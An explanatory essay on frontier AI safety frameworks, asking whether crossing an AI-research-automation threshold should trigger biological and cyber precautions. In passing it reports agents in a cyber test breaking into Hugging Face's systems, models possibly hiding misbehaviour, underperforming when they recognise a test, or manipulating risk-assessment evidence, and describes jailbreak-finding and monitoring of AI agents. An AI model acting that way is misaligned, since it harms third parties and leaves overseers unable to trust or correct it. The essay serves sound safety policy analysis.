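# What Crossing an AI Research Automation Threshold Should Trigger for Other Risk Domains

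## Capability thresholds and the automation of AI research

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy that names dangerous abilities its models might acquire and the precautions the developer will take if they do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for such abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to write their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU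 AI Act.

Most frameworks divide danger into risk domains, which the developer tracks separately. METR found that the most common are biological weapons, cyberattack and the automation of AI research. When AI begins to automate AI research, a developer has to decide whether its precautions against weapons and cyberattack are still good enough. The current frameworks that bear most directly on that decision are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and the policy that accompanied OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

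| Company | Framework | Version and date | Name for the research domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Automated R&D |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, April 15, 2025 | AI Self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Machine learning R&D |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the oldest of these by about a year. The company promised a revision in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but was still applying the existing thresholds the following month. In a separate document from May 2026 on its legal duties, OpenAI (2026) describes the framework as the foundation of its approach.

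### The if-then rule

If a model reaches a capability threshold, a described level of ability in one risk domain, a framework calls for a set of safeguards: misuse filters, limits on access, monitoring, and protection against theft. Under an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy or store a model if it was sufficiently far below the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the matching safeguards were already in place. Anthropic had also promised to pause if it couldn't get the safeguards ready in time, as GovAI recounts.

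Anthropic softened that promise in February 2026, when it separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It no longer commits unilaterally to the recommendations. It argues that if one careful developer stops, the least careful ones will set the pace of development.

Biology gives the simplest example. One of Anthropic's thresholds describes AI that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. METR notes that Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, for this ability with uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps novices. Anthropic also had the model attempt parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen and scored it on a public biology benchmark. The matching safeguards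 include classifiers (programs that screen requests and replies), exemptions for trusted users only, and payments to outsiders who find ways around the classifiers.

Safeguards also include security for the model weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, where the developer's filters don't apply, so securing only the company's website protects very little. Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison cover weight security.

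The clearest cyber example is OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in 2026, when the company responded before it was sure that the model had reached the threshold. Under OpenAI's two levels, a model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs safeguards before release, while a model at Critical could open up new routes and needs safeguards during development too. One way to reach Critical for cyberattack is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and it extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI had taken similar early steps in June 2025, when its models were approaching High in biology.

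OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in later tests, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

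To address the cyber threat, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse forbidden cyber requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also added monitors that can stop unauthorised actions and reserved the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

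A company also has to think about models it hasn't released. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before the public gets access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats it as a separate stage between research and external deployment. Models can cause damage even before internal deployment. In 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks.

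### What it means to automate AI research

Work at an AI laboratory runs in a loop. A researcher has an idea, such as a new way of rewarding a model for correct answers. Someone writes the code, tries the idea in small experiments and compares it with the old method. Ideas that do well go into a large training run, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Testers then examine the finished model, and their results suggest the next ideas. The loop requires skilled labour and computing power, both of which are scarce.

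AI research can be automated by degrees. A model can write code to a researcher's specification or run an experiment overnight. It can also help train its successor. Axios reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model trained with significant supervision from other models. At full automation, AI also chooses which ideas to pursue, and the company could manage without its human researchers. Reaching that level is one way to meet Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the computing power goes.

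Automating one part of AI research speeds up the whole process by less than it speeds up that part. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with five spent on coding and five on waiting for experiments to finish on a fixed number of chips. If AI cuts the coding time to nothing, the project still takes five weeks, which makes it only twice as fast.

### A model's ability and the rate of progress

A company can base a threshold for AI research automation on what a single model can do compared with human researchers, or on how fast models are improving across the company or the field. Testing a single model can't measure the rate of improvement, because that requires comparing a series of models. Google sets separate thresholds for "automation" and "acceleration", while Anthropic has one threshold that a company can reach in either way.

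Anthropic sets its threshold for pace at double the previous rate of progress, meaning as much capability gain in one year as the earlier trend would have given in two. In its policy's example, the computing power behind a model and the efficiency of the algorithms each triple in an ordinary year, for an effective increase of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 times. This differs from doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic (2026) reworded the policy in April 2026 after readers pointed out that it could be read either way. Doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress, for the same reason that instant coding only halved the ten-week project.

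Models' research ability and the pace of AI progress don't always rise together. A model might match an entire research staff but barely speed up progress because chips are scarce. Progress might also jump even though no single model could replace a team. Google expects acceleration to come more from systems of models built into workflows than from any one model. The pace can also rise because a company hired more people or bought more chips, so anyone measuring it also has to identify the cause.

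In November 2026, Anthropic published a safety assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns where the research is heading. In its roadmap the previous month, Anthropic had already treated the speed of research as a policy question separate from safeguards for particular models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

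Outsiders have a harder time checking how fast an AI company is moving than what its models can do. Anyone with access to a model can test it, but much of the evidence on pace is in the company's internal records. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR needed unpublished data and a private version of the Risk Report, Anthropic's periodic public assessment of catastrophic risks from its models. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

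For its AI research thresholds, Google may use evidence about the acceleration of its own research alongside formal tests, because it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into machine learning research than it does. With most other dangerous abilities, it has to assume that someone outside will try much harder than its own testers to draw the ability out of the model.

### A threshold that names a process

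A biological threshold describes a harm that someone could do with the model, so one can picture the attacker and the weapon and ask which safeguard would stop them. The research threshold describes a process that produces stronger models. Designing a better training method doesn't directly hurt anyone, and how much harm follows depends largely on what the resulting models can do in biology, cyberattack or some area that nobody tracks yet. Google calls research ability a "cross-cutting risk factor" for this reason. Anthropic warns that AI research alone could speed up progress so much that every other threat on its list develops very quickly.

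The companies also see dangers in the process of automating AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists new challenges for human control among the risks of self-improvement. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) add in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that models at this level may take actions nobody directed while helping to build and deploy other models. Google therefore extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments.

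The safeguards from the biology example, such as filters that block questions about pathogens, fit this domain badly. Blocking a company's own staff from using the AI to build a better model would make little sense, because that is what the company wants the AI for.

### Triggers that cross domains

An ordinary threshold triggers responses only in its own domain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary, lists the responses by category. High capability in biology and chemistry calls for security controls and, if the company releases the model, safeguards against misuse. Cyberattack has a separate entry. When Astra reached the Critical level for cyberattack, none of the steps OpenAI announced was specific to biology. Some of them would still help with biology, because better protection of the weights makes every kind of misuse harder.

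A cross-domain trigger is a rule under which crossing a threshold in one risk domain requires action in others, whatever those domains' own tests show. Suppose a company finds that AI has doubled its rate of progress, while its latest model scores well below the biological threshold. Ordinary triggers would leave its biological precautions unchanged, but a cross-domain trigger would require the company to act on biological risk.

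Crossing a threshold can trigger a modest response. In 2024 Anthropic changed its threshold for models that can replicate and survive on their own into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would prompt further evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards, instead of automatically triggering higher standards as it would have before.

A company could respond in four main ways, which it could combine. It could test for biological and cyber abilities more often, so that a fast-improving model is less likely to pass a threshold unnoticed. It could strengthen its safeguards in every domain without waiting for test results. It could produce an affirmative safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. It could also notify governments, which may need time to prepare their own defences.

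Google already has the option to run its early-warning tests more often if the rate of progress suggests that its safety buffer is no longer adequate. This is not a trigger, because Google decides whether to run the extra tests.

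## Why one threshold might call for action in other domains

The case for a cross-domain trigger has four premises:

1. Automating AI research speeds up AI progress in general.
2. General progress brings biological and cyber ability with it.
3. Tests, safeguards and laws take calendar time, which AI shortens less than it shortens research.
4. A margin that was safe at the old pace is therefore too thin at the new one.

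If all four hold, a company that crosses its AI research automation threshold has a reason to act on biological and cyberattack risks before its models reach the thresholds in those domains.

### A safeguard that arrives late

Suppose a company's best model is 12 months of ordinary progress away from a biological threshold, and the matching safeguard takes nine months to build. If the company starts building today and progress continues at its ordinary pace, the safeguard will be ready three months before the model reaches the threshold. If the pace doubles, the model will reach the threshold in month 6, three months before the safeguard is ready. Today's biology scores are the same in both cases, so the company can't tell from them which case it is in.

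| Pace of progress | Model reaches the threshold | Safeguard ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | Month 12 | Month 9 | 3 months early |
| 1.33 times | Month 9 | Month 9 | Just in time |
| 2 times | Month 6 | Month 9 | 3 months late |
| 5 times | Month 2.4 | Month 9 | 6.6 months late |

The break-even pace is the distance to the threshold divided by the building time, or 12 ÷ 9 = 1.33, so a speed-up of one third uses up the whole margin. Forecasts for 2026 fell on both sides of that pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recounts that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. At 1.3 times, the safeguard would be ready about a week early. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic was roughly double, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9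 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed.

To keep its three spare months at double pace, the company would have had to start when the model was still 24 months of ordinary progress away. It is too late for that, but if the company reacts to the change of pace now, it has six months to add staff, prepare a cruder filter or plan to hold the model back. It would lose all six by waiting for the biological threshold.

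The example assumes that someone can measure progress in months, which is difficult. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has a fixed unit the way temperature does. One extra point on a benchmark might be a large improvement at one end of the scale and a trivial one at the other, so "twice as fast" has no clear meaning. A company can partly avoid this problem by recording when it expects a model to pass a particular biology test, then checking whether one passes sooner.

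### Chips, experiments and the cause of a speed-up

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, make the fullest case that automated research would speed up AI in general. Their co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark. They describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that enlarge it further. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of researchers these companies now employ.

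Extra researchers help less and less as they use up the easy discoveries. Whether the loop can overcome this depends on the returns to research effort, or *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1, because ideas then get harder to find faster than the workforce grows. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times faster within about 18 months. They acknowledge that the data are limited and the models simplified.

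Computing power could well be a bottleneck, because researchers need it to test their ideas. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, better software alone can't set off an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues say the evidence on this is mixed. Training runs can also take three months or more, regardless of how many automated researchers there are.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts numbers on the compute objection with a formula that Greenblatt devised:

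progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Under this formula, doubling research labour on a fixed stock of chips makes progress only 1.46 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress takes about 3.5 times the labour. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had strong reason to expand its research computing along with its AI-assisted workforce. Allowing for that expansion reduces AI's own share of the company's acceleration to below half, compared with METR's tentative estimate of 80%.

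This is a good objection to the claim that AI caused the speed-up, but it does little to reduce the concern about biology. If the pace of progress has doubled, the model in the example reaches the biological threshold in month 6 whether the cause was AI, extra chips or both. The cause does affect whether the acceleration will continue and whether the company has crossed the research threshold. Anthropic's threshold for pace requires that automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. A company that doubled its pace purely by buying chips would have the same gap in its biological precautions without setting off any trigger. That is a reason to tie a cross-domain trigger to the pace of progress, whatever its cause.

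### Whether biology and cyberattack keep up

AI models that do well in one subject tend to do well in others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on different benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found positive correlations between all 28 pairs of the eight benchmarks it studied. Some of the correlation comes from progress over time, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2022 at almost anything. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years look more closely related than they are.

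Dangerous abilities haven't risen evenly. In cyberattack, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in November 2025 that the length of task a model could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The evidence in biology is harder to interpret. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, report that scores on a virology test rose from about 30% for GPT-4o in 2024 to about 52% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, while human experts average about 22%. But results changed much less in Anthropic's trials of how much a model helps people with the wider process. Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, and Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful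 than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, and a model that recognises a test may perform below its ability. METR's evidence of acceleration comes largely from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica points out, and much laboratory work doesn't have clear answers.

So the premise is well supported for cyberattack. In biology, it is well supported for models' knowledge but much less so for their ability to help someone do laboratory work. Anterola and colleagues think the practical barriers are weakening as AI design tools improve and laboratories automate more of their work.

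### What AI can and can't hurry

Defences are slower in biology than in cybersecurity. Chan and colleagues write that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but that a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture vaccines, ship them and give them to one patient at a time. Legal and institutional safeguards can also take years. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders both do most of their work on computers, so defenders with good AI may be able to keep up.

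The argument for a trigger therefore has a different weakness in each domain. Cyber defence may speed up along with cyber ability, which clearly rises with general progress. Biological defences clearly take time, but it is less certain that faster AI research brings the threat forward by the same amount.

A developer's own safeguards lie in between, since AI can write a filter quickly but can't speed up everything needed to show whether it works. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because its results are harder to measure. For example, developers may think they have made a model safer when it has learned to hide its misbehaviour. The paper also gives reasons for optimism: AI might help predict when and how attackers will strike, and rapid progress might push governments to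 act sooner.

Suppose that four of the nine months in the example are spent writing software, and the other five on trials with human testers and talks with outside partners. If AI halves the time spent on software, the whole job takes seven months, which still misses the deadline at double pace by a month. To meet it, AI would have to cut the software work from four months to one.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 AI company employees wrote that society may need to buy time to "develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that efforts to reduce risks may not keep up with development and that margins for error could become very small.

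### Would the other thresholds go off anyway?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still see no need for a new rule. If models get better at biology, biological tests will detect it and the ordinary precautions will follow. Companies have also acted before they were sure, as OpenAI did with Astra. In May 2025, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower biological threshold because it couldn't rule that out, and OpenAI took a similar step with GPT-5 that August. For these companies, a cross-domain trigger would mostly matter for the next level up, such as help with designing new biological weapons.

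A threshold can trigger exactly when it should and still be too late. In month 6 of the example, the biological test works perfectly, but the safeguard is still three months from completion. An early-warning level solves this only if the company sets it with the current pace of progress in mind. Google uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google may adjust these thresholds and its testing schedule when progress speeds up, which amounts to accepting the fourth premise.

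Early warning also needs a good test, and biology doesn't have one. Anterola and colleagues found no biological evaluation that still left models room to improve, had support beyond a single company, and covered the whole path from idea to attack. Models already score near the maximum on one set of questions about planning an attack, so those questions can't measure further progress. Researchers also can't check their estimates against real events, because there have been practically no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times. Cyber evaluators, by contrast, have records of past breaches and simulated company networks that a model can try to take over.

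For cyberattacks, the objection is persuasive when a company has explicit thresholds and has acted on them, as OpenAI has. It doesn't work when a company has no threshold. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic dropped the cyberattack category from its February 2026 policy without ever having settled on a threshold for it.

### The cost of false alarms

A cross-domain trigger might also go off when biological risk hasn't risen. The company may be wrong about its own pace, especially if it relies on models it hasn't built yet, as Anthropic did in November. Or it may be right about its pace while its models' biological ability stays on the old trend.

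Acting in other domains unnecessarily has drawbacks. Staff who are rebuilding biology filters aren't watching the AI agents that now do much of the company's research, and those agents are the more direct danger. Tighter filters also get in the way of legitimate biologists, and after a few false alarms, people may stop taking the trigger seriously. The drawbacks are greater if the response includes slowing down. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* says that such a decision "should not be taken lightly", because advanced AI could bring economic growth and new cures. The think tank still favours setting thresholds in advance and moving resources away from the riskiest research if a company exceeds them.

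How much certainty a company needs depends on what it plans to do. If a response costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth taking when the chance that the danger is real exceeds *C* ÷ *L*. A precaution that costs a twentieth of the loss it would prevent is therefore worth taking when that chance is above 5%. Fairly weak evidence can justify extra tests or an early start on a safeguard, but halting a release requires much stronger evidence. Because false alarms are possible, the automatic response should be cheap, but that possibility is a poor reason to have no response.

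Requiring stronger proof would also reduce false alarms, but it would delay the trigger. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold for all companies, met when a model causes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. This would produce few false alarms, but three months at five times the trend rate is 15 months of ordinary progress, and the biological threshold in the example was only 12 months away. Their proposal lets companies set stricter thresholds.

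### A brilliant AI researcher that is bad at biology

A hypothetical AI system designs training methods better than any human team but would fail a first-year biology exam. It easily crosses the research threshold but is no use to anyone who wants to make a biological weapon. Should its developer still take any action on biological risk?

The models that matter are the ones the system helps build, so its own ignorance is only partly reassuring. A better training method could let a successor learn from biology papers that the system never understood. Whether that happens depends on why AI abilities rise together. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* gives two possible explanations. Models may have some general ability that makes a smarter model better at nearly everything, or companies may work hard on each subject separately, for instance by buying training data for each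 one.

If one general ability drives the gains, the successors will improve at biology without anyone intending it. But they will improve only when someone chooses to work on biology if the gains come from separate work in each field, and an AI that is brilliant at research may not help much. Recent progress in maths and coding has relied on fast, checkable feedback, and Chan and colleagues say that biology may need slower and more expensive evidence from the real world. They also think AI could become superhuman in narrow areas long before it becomes superhuman in general. If the gains are separate, the trigger was a false alarm, because the biological threshold stays in month 12 and the safeguard is three months early.

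The rest of the argument is the same in both cases: research has sped up, and the safeguard still takes nine months. The conclusion therefore depends on the premise that general AI progress also improves biological ability. That premise only has to be partly true. In the example, AI as a whole improves twice as fast as before, but the safeguard is late if biological ability improves more than a third faster.

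The link to cyberattack is easy to see, because a system that writes and debugs the software for training AI models already has many of the skills an attacker needs.

Google warns that someone who stole a model with advanced research ability could use it to develop other dangerous abilities. A thief with enough chips could train a model in biology even if the developer never did. So even the narrow system justifies immediate, stronger protection for its weights, while the case for new biology filters depends on what its successors can do.

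### When the trigger would be unnecessary

The simplest way for a company to make the trigger unnecessary is to build and test the safeguards for the next level of danger in advance, so that they can't be late. Few companies will have done this in every domain.

A company could also define its early warnings by time instead of test scores. It might promise to start work on a safeguard whenever it expects a model to reach the relevant threshold within 18 months, and update the forecast with each new model. If the pace of progress doubled, the warning would come earlier without any cross-domain rule. This works only where the tests are good enough to support a forecast, which is currently more true of cyberattack than of biology.

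It would also help if the company were willing to hold its model back until the safeguard is ready. If the safeguard is three months late, the company then loses three months of sales and the public is no worse off. Anthropic used to promise something like this but no longer does so unconditionally. Some danger remains even if the company waits, because thieves can steal an unreleased model and a rival may not wait.

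Finally, the central premise could turn out to be wrong. If AI research ran at double speed for several generations of models, and good tests showed models' biological ability still rising at its old rate, there would be little reason to keep a trigger for biology. The tests would have to measure practical help with making a weapon, because models already score so well on knowledge questions.

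## What Anthropic's policy asks for at its threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* already contains something close to a cross-domain trigger, but the trigger is one of the recommendations that the company doesn't promise to follow on its own. The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026, and Zinner still treated it as current on November 12. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described further safety steps that the company hopes to formalise over time, so the written policy may change again.

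### Two ways to meet the threshold

The threshold, "Automated R&D in key domains", covers fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because it suits today's models and is easier to assess than the other fields. Another reason is Anthropic's concern that if AI research were automated, the other threats on its list could "develop very quickly". The list, which doesn't include cyberattacks, also covers known and novel types of chemical and biological weapons, and misaligned AI systems in sensitive positions.

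One way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic's models to be able to do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of what those employees cost. A model that could replace only nine in ten of them would not count. If the employees cost $1 billion a year, AI that did the same work for $5 billion presumably would.

Anthropic can also meet the threshold by acceleration, if all of these conditions hold:

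- It observes or expects double the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities.
- The pace is double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
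- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

The word "expects" allows the company to act on a forecast, as it did in November 2026.

In Anthropic's illustration, an ordinary year brings a 9-fold gain. Doubling the rate would bring an 81-fold gain in a year, because yearly gains multiply. An 18-fold gain would be only about 1.3 times the ordinary pace.

The result depends heavily on what the baseline includes. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that the ordinary pace of progress from 2018 to 2024 was about 35-fold a year, multiplying 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after a model's main training. Two years of progress at that pace would be about 1,200-fold, a figure Anthropic gave as roughly 1,000. Against that baseline, an 81-fold year is only 1.24 times the ordinary pace. Most of the difference between the two baselines comes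 from the improvements after training, which the newer example leaves out.

Anthropic added the comparison with the fastest earlier pace in July 2026. In April, it had compared the pace only with what it would expect without AI's help, and had asked only whether the trend "could lead" to greater acceleration. Suppose ideas have become so hard to find that progress without AI would have slowed from 9-fold to 3-fold a year, and AI keeps it at 9-fold. That is double the pace without AI, because two years of 3-fold progress now take one year, even though models are improving no faster than they used to.

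Anthropic decided such a case shouldn't count, because whatever was slowing progress might keep cancelling out the gains from AI. With the added comparison, the company in this example would need an 81-fold gain in one year. Anthropic also changed "could lead" to "seems likely to lead". It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, but admits this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

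The new wording makes sense for biology. If AI only prevents a slowdown, models reach the biological threshold no sooner than before, and the safeguard is still ready in time. But it also makes a threshold that already came late harder to meet. In the earlier example, a speed-up of one third used up the whole safety margin, and a company could go well past that without coming close to doubling its speed.

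### The company's plan and the industry's

For automated research, Anthropic's plan for itself and its recommendation for the industry compare as follows.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | In-house testing that finds more ways past the safeguards than outside bounty hunters do | A strong argument that no user or team, even one with a leading state behind it, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
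| Theft of model weights | Ambitious and possibly unconventional security research | The same argument, extended to anyone who steals the weights |
| Malicious staff | Central logs of all critical development work, with AI checking them | A strong argument that even insiders with the most access get no significant help towards a catastrophe |
| The models themselves | Systematic assessments of how Claude behaves | A strong argument that the models did not acquire dangerous goals in training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own |

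Anthropic's plan consists of long projects, some of which it began well before it met the threshold. By April 2026, it had launched the security projects, which it calls "moonshots". In the logging project, called "eyes on everything", Anthropic wants AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and training methods that conflict with the published constitution for its models. To assess Claude, it plans to use mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. It also plans to have testers try to defeat its auditing methods.

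Anthropic finished the testing goal, the part of the plan most specific to biology, on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. It compared the system with the bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11. Anthropic had only moderate confidence of success when it set the goal in February. It wanted to prepare for state-sponsored attackers with large teams, which a bounty programme with a few hundred participants can't imitate.

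Anthropic describes the goals in its roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and promises to grade its own progress on them. Crossing the threshold therefore changes little about what the policy asks of the company itself. If Anthropic had finished every roadmap project a month before crossing, it would only have to publish Risk Reports on the results and submit them to outside review.

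### A trigger for every domain

The industry recommendation is much broader. For known types of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic thinks a developer should argue that individuals and fairly small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. For novel weapons, the argument should cover better-equipped attackers. This second argument is due once a model can replace one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, so that a well-funded team no longer needs to recruit one. In both cases, the model's ability in chemistry or biology determines when the argument is due.

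At the research threshold, Anthropic's policy asks for the argument regardless of the biology test results, and the argument covers every kind of catastrophic harm by every kind of user. The recommendation is therefore in effect a cross-domain trigger, although Anthropic doesn't use the term.

The company in the earlier example has doubled its pace of research, but its best model is still well short of the biological threshold. It doesn't have to do anything new under the two weapons rows. Under the research row, it should argue that even a state weapons programme would get no significant help towards a catastrophe from using its model or stealing the weights. Low biology scores could support that argument, so the company wouldn't necessarily need new filters. But it would have to show that the scores are reliable and that the tests cover what a state programme could do with the model.

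The recommendation also covers catastrophic cyberattacks, even though the policy has no cyber threshold. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" only for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Shutting down one hospital network probably wouldn't qualify, but disabling power grids across a continent might.

Anthropic gives some idea of what a convincing argument would require. Security would probably have to be around level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, a US research organisation, which means stopping most standard operations by the most capable state hackers. A developer would also have to restrict its own people, including the chief executive, because internal tools have fewer limits than public products and an insider might modify a model.

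At this threshold, AI may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, and it may be good at deception. Anthropic therefore recommends very high standards of evidence and a careful check on whether AI systems have manipulated any of it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) already includes Claude's own review of the company's misalignment assessment.

Anthropic doesn't commit to any of this unilaterally, and its expectations for itself vary by threshold. It expects, but doesn't guarantee, that it will continuously meet the recommended standard for known types of weapons and for misaligned AI in sensitive positions. It states no such expectation for novel weapons. The recommendation for automated research is the widest in the policy, but Anthropic's statement of intent for it is one of the weakest. Anthropic "broadly" expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, which a company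 could do without having a strong argument.

### What Anthropic has to publish

Anthropic's firmer commitments concern disclosure. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must discuss whether it believes it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the recommended standard. Anthropic can fall short of its recommendation, but it has promised to say so if it does. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

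If Anthropic argues that going ahead is acceptable partly because competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, it must compare its safeguards with those of its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance, must approve the Risk Report in addition to the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

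A model that crosses the research threshold becomes "highly capable", which can make external review mandatory. If a Risk Report covers such a model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge the report's conclusions, at least one external reviewer has to examine the private version. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there, and the trust has to approve them. They assess both Anthropic's reasoning and its cuts, and Anthropic asks them to publish their findings. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review whether or not a model is highly capable.

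The chief executive and the responsible officer decide before the review, so their decision does not depend on the reviewers' approval. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It hopes to move the review earlier and may eventually require this.

Anthropic had not designated any model as over the threshold when METR reviewed the August report, so the rule for highly capable models didn't require a review. Anthropic could remove non-public information from what METR published, but METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. According to Zinner, METR's broader assessment lists forecasts for future models among the information it couldn't share. A company that meets the threshold based on a forecast is relying on that kind of evidence.

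The definition of "highly capable" is also incomplete. It describes a model, but Anthropic can meet the threshold through its overall pace, including the pace it expects from models it hasn't built. In November, Anthropic judged that the company had met the threshold but its newest released model had not. The definition doesn't settle whether any existing model became highly capable as a result, so it is unclear whether the rule on outside review applies yet.

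A separate deadline covers models deployed internally. If Anthropic determines that such a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, so a model could be in use for some time before then.

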